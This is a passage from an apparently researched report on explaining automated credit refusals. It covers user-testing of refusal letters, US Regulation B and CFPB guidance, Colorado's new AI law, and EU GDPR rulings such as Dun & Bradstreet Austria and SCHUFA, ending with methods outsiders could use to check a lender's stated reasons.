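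The audit had few volunteers, but that matters less than it would in a survey because one counterexample is enough to show that explanations aren't always complete. However, the audit didn't measure what people understood from the explanations. Some people may also prefer broad reasons. Quartz describes research in which people preferred to be told that they saw an ad because of their loyalty to a brand rather than their exact purchases, though they also wanted explanations to be specific. Facebook told Quartz that it tries to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before publication.

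The company, now called Meta, has since added more detail. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes it Easier to Understand Why an Ad is Shown* describes a change that let users see more reasons, including the interests or categories behind an ad. Digiday's *Ad buyers see gaps in Facebook’s new ad-transparency tool* reports that users could also see which contact details an advertiser had uploaded and which broker or agency might have supplied them, but advertisers said details were still missing.

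In February 2023, Meta began to give information about how it uses machine learning to choose ads. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who work at Meta, say this was difficult because the models use an extremely complex set of features and make unintuitive connections. Most recently, Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announces that a single setting now covers how Meta uses data from other businesses for ads, feeds and AI responses, and that the company is discontinuing a separate setting for activity outside its services. The audit's main example would probably have a different result today, since Meta now discloses uploaded contact lists, but this doesn't show that its explanations are complete.

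### A test plan for the lender's letter

A reviewer could test the letter in the worked model with a few hundred people who resemble the lender's applicants. Each person would play the refused applicant and receive a description of the applicant's finances in everyday units. The reviewer would randomly give each person one of four letters: an empty one ("our model considered your details and your score was too low"), one with the original concepts, one with narrower concepts such as "credit card balances" and "spending patterns", or one with named features. Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of getting any explanation at all.

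1. **Check the names.** *ConEx* (2026) describes a study in which 58 people said whether they recognised each concept and described it in one or two words, so that the researchers could measure how similar the descriptions were. The reviewer should also ask which facts about a person each concept covers. If half the readers think "existing debt" excludes credit cards, the lender needs a different name.
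2. **Test prediction.** Show everyone the same ten applications, five approved and five refused, and ask what the model decided. Someone who always answers "refused" will get five right, so the letter has to do better than that.
3. **Test change.** Let people improve one feature by one standard deviation and run the result through the model. The best choice, fewer missed payments, raises the approval probability by 0.23, while fewer instalment loans raises it by 0.06. A study at a retailer, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), similarly asked users to predict or manipulate a model's output.
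4. **Test error-spotting.** For half the participants, base the refusal on a wrong pawn-shop record. Ask everyone whether they would contest the decision and on what grounds. Count how many people find the error, and how many of the others contest records that are correct.
5. **Ask about satisfaction, trust and confidence separately.** Do this both before and after the tasks. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study in which people rated their own understanding lower once they had taken a test of it.

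To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of people who find the error, the reviewer needs about 97 participants with the wrong record for each letter. Only half of the participants get the wrong record, so the reviewer needs nearly 200 people per letter, or almost 800 in all. If this is too expensive, the reviewer can drop the group with correct records or test fewer letters.

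Language models can stand in for human readers in a cheap first trial of concept explanations. *ConSim* (2025) uses them this way, but only to decide which human studies are worth running. The models may also share people's weaknesses. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models judge energy forecasts with and without written explanations. The explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks, and this increase in confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

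The reviewer should decide before the test what counts as a pass. At a minimum, the concept letter should do better than the empty one on prediction, change and error-spotting. It will probably fail on error-spotting, because nobody can recognise a wrong pawn-shop record without learning that the lender has one. The lender could then let applicants check every record it holds about them, including those the model doesn't use. The pawn-shop entry would be one among many, so applicants could correct it without learning that it affects the score. The reviewer should test this as a fifth version, since people may not bother to check a long list.

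## United States: reasons must be specific

A letter that readers understand must also satisfy the law. In the United States, the main rules for lenders come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and from Regulation B, which fills in the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. Under these rules a lender can keep its weights and threshold secret, but its letter probably can't describe pawn-shop spending as "financial stability".

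### What an adverse action notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send a written notice that includes its name and address, a statement of the ban on discrimination, the federal agency that enforces the ban, and the principal reasons for the refusal, which must be specific. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or scored too few points is not enough.

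The lender can leave the reasons out of the first notice if it tells applicants that they have a right to them. Applicants then have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that wants to reveal as little as possible might prefer this option, since some applicants will never ask.

Congress wanted applicants to learn something they could use. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives three examples of helpful reasons: short residence in the area, a recent change of job and an "already over-extended financial situation". The last is about as broad as "existing debt", so Congress doesn't seem to have objected to general language as such, although the CFPB's commentary is stricter.

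### How broad a reason can be

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters and comments on how to use them. According to one comment, a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". The broader phrase isn't exactly false, but it could lead an applicant to collect references that the lender will ignore. A lender that considers both kinds as distinct factors should also treat them separately in its letters. This is close to a rule against merging several features into one concept.

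The sample forms do contain some broad reasons, such as "limited credit experience" and "poor credit performance with us". Proper use of the forms satisfies the requirement to give reasons, so a lender could argue that the CFPB accepts this level of generality. But ticking the closest reason on the form isn't enough, because a reason is safe only if it describes what the lender actually used.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these rules to complex models and unusual data. The agency has since withdrawn the circular, but its examples are still the most detailed official account of how specific a reason should be. The table lists them alongside the example about references.

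| What the lender used | Too broad | What the CFPB expected instead |
|---|---|---|
| Bank references only | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" |
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | The profession itself as the reason |
| Where a customer shops or what they buy | "Purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" | Details such as the type of shop, its location or the type of goods |

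The profession example is the hardest for anyone who wants to explain decisions in concepts. The CFPB's view was that even if a lender believes profession matters because it predicts income, that probably makes no difference, because the model used the profession and not a projected income. By the same reasoning, "financial stability" is the lender's theory of why pawn-shop spending matters, and the model used only the spending.

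The lender can still name a factor without giving its value. One of the sample letters gives "type of occupation" as a reason but doesn't specify the applicant's occupation.

The circular also explains that specific reasons matter more when a model uses data from outside a person's application or credit file. People are unlikely to guess that such data were used, especially if the data seem to have little to do with their finances. These are also the data that a lender most wants to hide, since data that surprise applicants may also be new to competitors.

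### Which of these rules still apply

According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 on 12 May 2025. Circular 2022-03 had affirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific reasons, just as other lenders must. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but in the meantime it did not intend to prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

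Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the rules they interpreted. The CFPB had said in Circular 2023-03 that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties.

| Rule or example | Source | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and principal | Regulation B | In force |
| A low score or "internal standards" is not a sufficient reason | Regulation B | In force |
| Reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and no principal reason may be left out | Official commentary | In force |
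| "Insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references" | Official commentary | In force |
| Profession is not "insufficient projected income" | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |
| "Purchasing history" is likely too vague | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |
| A complex algorithm is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn, though Regulation B makes no exception for algorithms |

The CFPB has also amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the CFPB removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes. None of these amendments affects what the notices must contain, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still includes the requirements in the table.

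The end of the effects test reduces what some applicants can do with a specific reason. The test let people challenge a neutral-looking feature because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Someone who discovers that pawn-shop spending counted against them can no longer make that argument under Regulation B, although they can still dispute the record if it is wrong.

Lenders probably face less risk of federal enforcement than they did in 2024. But the CFPB shares its authority with state attorneys general and other regulators, and consumers can sue. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew that day and explains how consumer lawyers can still use them in litigation. A judge could find the reasoning about "purchasing history" persuasive even though the agency no longer endorses it.

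### Would "financial stability" do?

The lender in the worked model must first identify the principal reasons. The CFPB allows it to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

The comparison with all applicants gives the contributions in the original table, because every average in the worked model is zero. The comparison with people who only just passed takes another step. Their score is about 0, which is 1.0 below the average score. If the features are independent and normally distributed, each one accounts on average for a share of that gap in proportion to its squared weight:

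average contribution among people at the threshold = −1.0 × βⱼ² / (sum of all the squared weights)

The squared weights add up to 2.95. That group's average for pawn-shop spending is therefore −0.81 / 2.95, or about −0.27, so the applicant's −0.9 is 0.63 worse than average. The results for the four harmful features are as follows.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people who only just passed |
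|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −1.2 | −0.98 |
| Pawn-shop spending | −0.9 | −0.63 |
| Missed payments in the past year | −0.4 | −0.06 |
| Months since last missed payment | −0.3 | −0.22 |

Both methods rank pawn-shop spending second, so it is very hard to deny that it was a principal reason. The letter that gives only "existing debt" and "payment record" therefore breaks the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

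Adding "financial stability" to the letter probably wouldn't fix this. The model scores months at address and pawn-shop spending as separate factors, and only the spending hurt this applicant. An applicant also couldn't tell from that phrase that it refers to shopping.

The compromise, "spending patterns", is better but still risky because it is nearly the same as "purchasing history", which the CFPB called likely insufficient. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. Now that the circular has been withdrawn, a lender could argue that "spending patterns" is specific enough, but "spending at pawn shops" would be much safer.

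"Existing debt" has the same defect as "credit references", because it covers both card utilisation and instalment loans, and the applicant's loans raised their score. "Share of your credit card limit in use" would be accurate. The lender couldn't tick "excessive obligations in relation to income" on the sample form, because the model doesn't use income. "Payment record" is more likely to be acceptable, because both of its features counted against the applicant and one of the sample letters refers in similarly broad terms to a history of making payments on time.

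A lender might try to get around this by rebuilding its model to first calculate a "financial stability" score from the two features and then decide from the three concept scores, as a concept bottleneck does. It could then claim that financial stability was the factor it actually scored, even though the arithmetic and the decisions would be the same as before. Regulation B doesn't address this directly, but a court would have good reason to reject the claim, because accepting it would let any lender escape the requirement by adding a subtotal with a vague name.

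### What the lender can keep secret

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB accepts "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender also doesn't have to explain what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. If "age of automobile" was a reason, the lender must give it, even if the applicant can't see the connection.

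Regulation B also doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, and the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. In the worked model, a letter could therefore list four short phrases: share of card limit in use, spending at pawn shops, missed payments in the past year, and time since the last missed payment. The letter wouldn't include any weights, values, contributions or thresholds. An opponent who read it would learn four of the six features but would still need many test applications to copy the model.

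The notice rules protect a model's arithmetic but not an unusual feature. Concept-level explanations can protect an unusual feature, though they often aren't needed to protect familiar ones. The rules aren't ideal for applicants either. For example, "number of open instalment loans" would be an acceptable reason, but it doesn't tell the applicant whether they have too many or too few.

A lender that doesn't want to reveal a feature can stop using it or use it in fewer decisions. In the worked model, the lender could screen everyone with the other five features and check pawn-shop spending only for those who pass. The applicant would score −0.2 without pawn-shop spending, so they would still be refused, but at the first stage. For systems that combine a score with a human judgment, the CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed. It doesn't cover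 two scoring stages, but the same logic seems to apply, so an honest letter to this applicant could leave pawn shops out.

However, the lender would turn away good customers. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the two-stage system would refuse about 8 percent of the applicants whom the present model accepts, because low pawn-shop spending could no longer make up for other weaknesses. About a quarter of refusals would still come from the second stage. Those letters would have to mention pawn shops, and a competitor could learn from a single letter that the lender considers pawn-shop spending.

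### Credit scores and FICO's compromise

When lenders rely on a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires them to disclose the score and its "key factors". As the CFPB notes, the act defines these as the reasons that lowered this particular person's score, in order of importance. There are generally at most four, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. Landlords, employers and insurers must also give notice under the act when they turn someone down because of a credit report.

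A lender can't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act just by passing on the key factors behind a credit score, because they don't necessarily explain the refusal. For example, an applicant's score might be low mainly because of their card balances, while the lender refused them because their income was too small for the loan. The lender then has to give income as a reason for the refusal and list the card balances as a key factor in the score.

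FICO has explained its credit scores for decades without publishing the formula. It publishes the rounded percentage of the score that each of five broad categories accounts for. It also sends lenders reason codes for the main factors behind each person's score, but neither the percentages nor the codes reveal the formula's individual weights.

The lender in the worked model could publish similar shares. The sizes of its six weights add up to 3.9. Payment record accounts for 1.5 of that, or 38 percent, financial stability for 33 percent and existing debt for 28 percent. These figures wouldn't reveal that the model uses pawn-shop spending, and would give competitors only a rough idea of the weights. But they would explain the refusal poorly, because existing debt counted most against this applicant even though it has the smallest share.

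FICO can give individual reasons without revealing its secret because its categories cover things people already expect a credit score to include. Its secret is mostly how it measures and combines them. The lender in the worked model has a harder problem because its secret is the feature itself. It could copy FICO's public categories, but its individual letters would still have to mention pawn shops.

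### Colorado: showing the data

Lenders in Colorado will have to reveal more starting on 1 January 2027. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It drops many of the old one's procedural duties, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

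The new law is narrower, but it could be worse for a lender with a secret feature. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A federal notice lists only the principal reasons, whereas in Colorado the applicant in the worked model would see all six figures, including the two that helped them.

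A concept-level letter lacks this remedy. A letter that named a pawn-shop record would let an applicant who had someone else's record in their file spot the mistake and have it corrected, without knowing how much weight the model gave it.

The same list would reveal the feature to any competitor who knew a refused customer. It would also make the model easier to copy. Applicants usually don't know exactly which figures a lender has about them, but each list would pair those figures with a decision, which is the data an opponent needs to train a surrogate. One list is of little use for this, but a few hundred could be valuable. If the lender buried the pawn-shop record among everything else it holds about the person, that may not count as showing people what the AI used.

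The lender could try to claim trade secret protection, but that claim fits its weights and threshold much better than it fits a customer's own pawn-shop record, because customers can't correct a record they aren't allowed to see. Before relying on this claim, the lender would need to find an exception in the act or the state's rules that covers the inputs as well as the formula.

The state has only just settled those rules. Its October draft kept the January start date, and in the accompanying letter the state promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the state and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after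 publication of the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines.

Colorado had adopted the rules by 2 December. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover automated decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications, and set out when a company can decline a customer's request for human review. A lender that uses its model to manage existing loans will therefore have to prepare explanations for those decisions too.

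California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that the two states have very different thresholds for which systems they cover, and that many systems may fall outside California's rules. If a lender uses one model nationwide, a feature it discloses in one state is no longer secret in the others, so it should plan for the strictest state where it lends.

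## European Union: explaining the procedure and showing secrets to a court

In the European Union, a lender that automatically refuses people must explain how it reached the decision, and it can't decide for itself whether a trade secret exempts it from doing so. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the EU's Court of Justice that began with a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

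### A refusal that contradicted the score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as too low. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

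The agency had provided her with only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand how the score came about.

The ruling became final, but CK got no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed that the explanation didn't fit the facts. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The agency had apparently explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

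The same contradiction can arise in the worked model. Suppose the lender claims that all six features count equally, each with a weight of 0.65, the average size of the real weights. The applicant would then score +0.025 and get the loan, while the real weights give −1.1 and a refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed four things the agency had to disclose.

| What the expert wanted | Equivalent in the worked model | What it would reveal |
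|---|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | The applicant's six figures | Which features the model uses |
| The mathematical formula | The weights and intercept | The whole function |
| The value CK received for each factor | Roughly, the six contributions | The weights, in combination with the six figures |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | None, because every change in a feature changes the score | The cut-offs, if a scorecard awards points by band |

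The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated with the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

A lender that wants to keep its model's weights secret has to withhold both the formula and the contributions in this list.

### What the Court decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

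The phone operator had refused CK, but the agency owed the explanation because of a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA. In that judgment, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score.

Scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The Court held that it does, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The company must concisely and intelligibly explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if they are complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

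The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court doesn't use the term.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for a lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate, or from a model that imitates experts' reasons, because it may describe a procedure it never applied. A high fidelity score would be a weak defence, since a surrogate can match the model's scores for the wrong reasons. Adding up the model's own contributions is much safer. The Court also told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the real assessment had produced its result, and treated the difference between that result and the "equal weighting" score as part of the logic the company had to explain.

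### What a concept can and can't cover

Under this judgment, a lender can describe its logic in general terms, but it must name the personal data it used, not just a concept that covers the data. In the worked model, it could write that it compares six facts about each applicant with the average, adds or subtracts points for each, and refuses anyone whose total is too low. It could add that debts and payment record together carry about two thirds of the weight. None of this would reveal an individual weight. But the letter would also have to name the six facts, because an applicant couldn't tell from "financial stability" that the lender looked at their spending in pawn shops.

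The European duty is stricter than the American rule in one respect. A US notice needs only the principal reasons, so the lender can leave out features that helped the applicant or barely mattered. The European duty covers the data used in the decision, including this applicant's long stay at one address.

People can also demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not it used the data in a decision. But if the lender sent the applicant this copy and a letter that mentions only concepts, that would probably not be enough, because neither would show that the lender had used the pawn-shop record.

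A carefully chosen counterfactual has the same problem. The lender could truthfully write that the applicant would have got the loan with average card utilisation, which is useful advice but leaves out five of the six features. It is safer to name all six and then give the counterfactual, rounded to "about average" so that it reveals less to competitors.

### Where the Court and its adviser differ

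Before the judges ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), an independent adviser to the Court, proposed much the same result but would have given CK more in two respects.

| Issue | Advocate General | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The company needn't disclose it, because people without technical expertise couldn't understand it | A complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation |
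| Weighting | The company should describe its method, its criteria and their weighting | The company must explain its procedure and principles, with no express mention of weighting |
| Checking the explanation | The person must be able to verify that it is accurate and fits the result | No such requirement, although the Vienna court asked about it directly |
| Trade secrets | A regulator or court weighs the interests in each case | The same |

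The difference over weighting may be small in practice. Richard de la Tour relied on European regulators' guidelines, which recommend telling people the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". Percentages for whole concepts, like the ones FICO publishes, would fit that description. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding, but it goes slightly further than this part of the judgment by saying that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

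The difference over checking matters more because most people who receive a false but plausible explanation have no sign that it is wrong. CK knew something was wrong only because her good score contradicted the refusal. Richard de la Tour reported that the expert wanted CK to see at least 25 comparable cases, and he accepted that anonymised examples could help people understand a decision. The Court didn't require any examples. Unless the company offers something like a cryptographic check, an applicant who doubts its explanation has to persuade a regulator or a court to look inside the model.

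### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the result in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see.

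The lender in the worked model could well show that it has trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that isn't generally known or easy to obtain in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The weights fit this definition, and so does the discovery that pawn-shop spending predicts default, if competitors haven't also made it. But trade secrets are still subject to the balancing exercise.

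The lender could probably keep its weights secret, because an applicant can contest the refusal without knowing whether pawn-shop spending counts 0.9 or 0.8 per standard deviation. The feature itself would be harder to keep secret, because an applicant can't contest the refusal over a wrong pawn-shop record without knowing that the record counted. A regulator would therefore have a strong reason to order the lender to disclose the feature. The Court didn't rule out keeping it secret, so the lender could try, but it would have to reveal the feature to the regulator first.

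Revealing a secret to a regulator is much less risky than revealing it to the public, because the GDPR binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings and remove secret passages from published judgments. But the courts must give access to at least one person from each side and to both sides' lawyers. A court that borrowed these rules for a case like CK's might therefore show the model to the applicant as well.

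### What courts and regulators have done since

The Austrian provision has not been repealed, but datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, explains that authorities and courts must no longer apply it. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of a scoring procedure would probably not be enough, and that an explanation must address the individual case. Companies that claim trade secrecy must be ready to give the authority the information. It also reminded companies that it can fine them for withholding information from the person concerned or failing to cooperate with the authority.

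In September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ruled against the credit agency KSV1870. An energy supplier had automatically refused a customer because of a score the agency had generated automatically. According to noyb, the privacy group that represented the customer, no one informed the customer that this was happening. The authority found that the agency had made an unlawful automated decision and had failed to explain its logic. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority prohibited the agency from scoring this customer for automated decisions without their consent. Explaining an automated decision does not make it lawful if the GDPR prohibits it.

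A decision the following month is closer to the worked example. Another person had asked a credit agency how it calculated their scores, and the agency provided basic data but no intelligible explanation. The Datenschutzbehörde ordered it to explain which personal data it used, the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, and the importance of each input. The agency could still challenge the decision when the authority described it in its report on 2025. If other authorities follow this approach, naming six features without indicating their importance won't be enough.

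Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since narrowed the right. A mail-order company had looked up someone's score in 2019, and that person later asked the credit agency for an explanation. A lower court ordered one because companies that buy such scores rely on them. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the order in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular automated decision about this person, or what effect it had. It isn't enough that a score might count against someone. The ruling helps an agency whose scores nobody has yet used to refuse the person, but not the lender in the worked model, which has refused a specific applicant.

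In another scoring case decided the same day, the court held that general economic statistics don't become someone's personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate that person's score, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). The score itself and other probability estimates about an individual are personal data. The court did not decide whether an agency must disclose the statistics as part of the logic of a decision.

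By this reasoning, the averages the lender uses to scale its features are not the applicant's personal data. But the applicant's contributions arguably are personal data, since −0.9 for pawn-shop spending is an assessment of one particular person. If a court agreed, the applicant could ask for all six contributions under the general right of access and then work out the weights. The lender would have to claim a trade secret to stop this.

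German courts have also ordered credit agencies to explain more. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the Bavarian regional court LG Bayreuth required an explanation of which inputs counted, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy was no obstacle. When a company pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that the score largely determined the company's decision, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is easier on applicants than the Austrian approach, because they rarely know how a company uses the scores it buys.

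The most detailed of these rulings concerns SCHUFA. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a person with no record of missed payments who applied for a 5,000-euro loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96 percent. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant what kinds of data it generally used but not what had produced this score. The regional data protection commissioner accepted this answer in 2020.

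In November 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden told the commissioner to intervene. SCHUFA has to identify the data it used, rank them by their influence on this score, and explain how changes in the data would alter the score and why each kind of data predicts repayment. It can keep its formula, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. The court found that the bank relied on the score enough for these duties to apply, although the bank had argued that the score was only one factor among many. A lender therefore can't easily escape these duties by adding a few other checks. The court gave permission to appeal.

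For the worked model, this comes close to requiring a ranked list of named features. A ranking of six features reveals more than a ranking of three concepts (at most about 9.5 bits, compared with 2.6), but it still includes no weights. The lender must also explain why a feature predicts repayment, which US notices do not require. A lender that has only observed that pawn shop customers default more often might struggle to give a convincing reason.

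### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

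The right in Article 86 matters most when a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR's duty to explain covers only solely automated decisions and Article 86 has no such limit. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little for the applicant in the worked model, whom the lender refused automatically.

"Main elements" seems to leave more room for an explanation in general concepts than the duty to identify the personal data used. A loan officer who considers a score alongside an interview might be able to explain the score's role and mention "existing debt" without listing every feature. But a court could read the phrase more strictly, and the applicant can still ask for a copy of their data under the GDPR. The EU has been revising the act's timetable, so a lender needs to check when Article 86 begins to apply to its system. A lender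 with a formula as simple as the one in the worked example could also argue that it isn't using AI at all.

### What publishing its score has cost SCHUFA

SCHUFA went much further than the Wiesbaden court required. The trade association BIIA (2025) reported that SCHUFA announced a fully public score in April 2025, planned to launch it late that year, and then postponed the launch until more companies had adapted their systems. The score became available to consumers on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*.

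The published rules let people improve their scores and also remove some reasons to worry. For example, PwC Legal explains that SCHUFA now counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing several loan offers no longer loses people extra points. An enquiry and the contract it leads to also count as one event instead of two. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA states that it does not use age, origin, sex or name to calculate the score.

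SCHUFA had promised to publish everything about its new score before launching it, so the Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason for it to keep its explanation of the 2018 score secret. A lender that publishes one model may therefore find it harder to defend the secrecy of its others. SCHUFA welcomed the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment as support for its move to transparency, according to heise online's *ECJ*.

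The commercial cost isn't clear yet. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of 304 million euros, up 5 percent. Excluding a one-off gain, operating profit fell 11.2 percent to 61 million euros. But these figures cover the year before consumers could see the new score, so they are only a baseline. They also can't show whether a score with twelve criteria predicts defaults as well as the more complicated ones it replaces, which is probably what SCHUFA's customers care about most.

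SCHUFA also has less to lose from publication than most lenders. It holds 943 million records on nearly 68 million people and 6 million businesses, and a competitor who copies the points table still can't score anyone without similar records. The lender in the worked model lacks this protection, because any bank that can see its customers' card payments could start counting pawn-shop purchases as soon as it learned that they predict default.

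SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new score, including 8 of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expects about 50 percent, and 25 of the top 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they change, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that companies dislike a public score. But until a company switches, it can turn someone down because of an older score they can't see, even if they added up their published points correctly and found that their new score is good.

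## Letting outsiders check an explanation without publishing the model

An applicant whose refusal letter gives "existing debt" and "payment record" as reasons can check that they have debts and have missed payments, but not that these are why the lender refused them. A dishonest lender could send the same letter to someone it refused because of their age, and few people would object, since most have some debt. Even an honest lender can't easily prove that its stated reasons are the real ones without showing its model.

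### One person with one letter

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their white shoes. A guest can confirm that their shoes are white and that a ban on white shoes would keep them out. But they would also need to know whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes, and they can't learn that from one visit.

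An explanation of a single decision can't show whether the company's rule ignores the hidden feature. Of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore it, exactly half give the person the answer they received, so there is always such a rule that fits the decision.

Two guests can learn more by comparing notes. If both wore white shoes and only one got in, the shoes can't be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a company that hides a feature its decisions depend on always leaves at least one such contradiction, but finding it may take many attempts. If a share p of the pairs that people compare contain a contradiction, then

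chance of finding one in n pairs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To estimate p, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and treated employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner as the four hidden features. They then gave each of 50 applicants the hidden features of the other 49. The decision changed in 4.25 percent of cases when they swapped all four features, but in only 0.27 percent when they swapped just sex and status. They calculate that a user would need 160 and 2,555 pairs, respectively, to be 99 percent sure of finding a contradiction. By the formula above, 107 and 1,704 pairs would be enough for 99 percent, and their larger numbers give 99.9 percent.

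Pawn-shop spending would be easier to catch because it has a large weight. If the features in the worked model are independent and normally distributed, about 20 percent of pairs of people who match on everything except pawn-shop spending get different decisions, so 21 pairs would be enough to catch it. The hard part would be finding people who match on the other five features without knowing what those features are.

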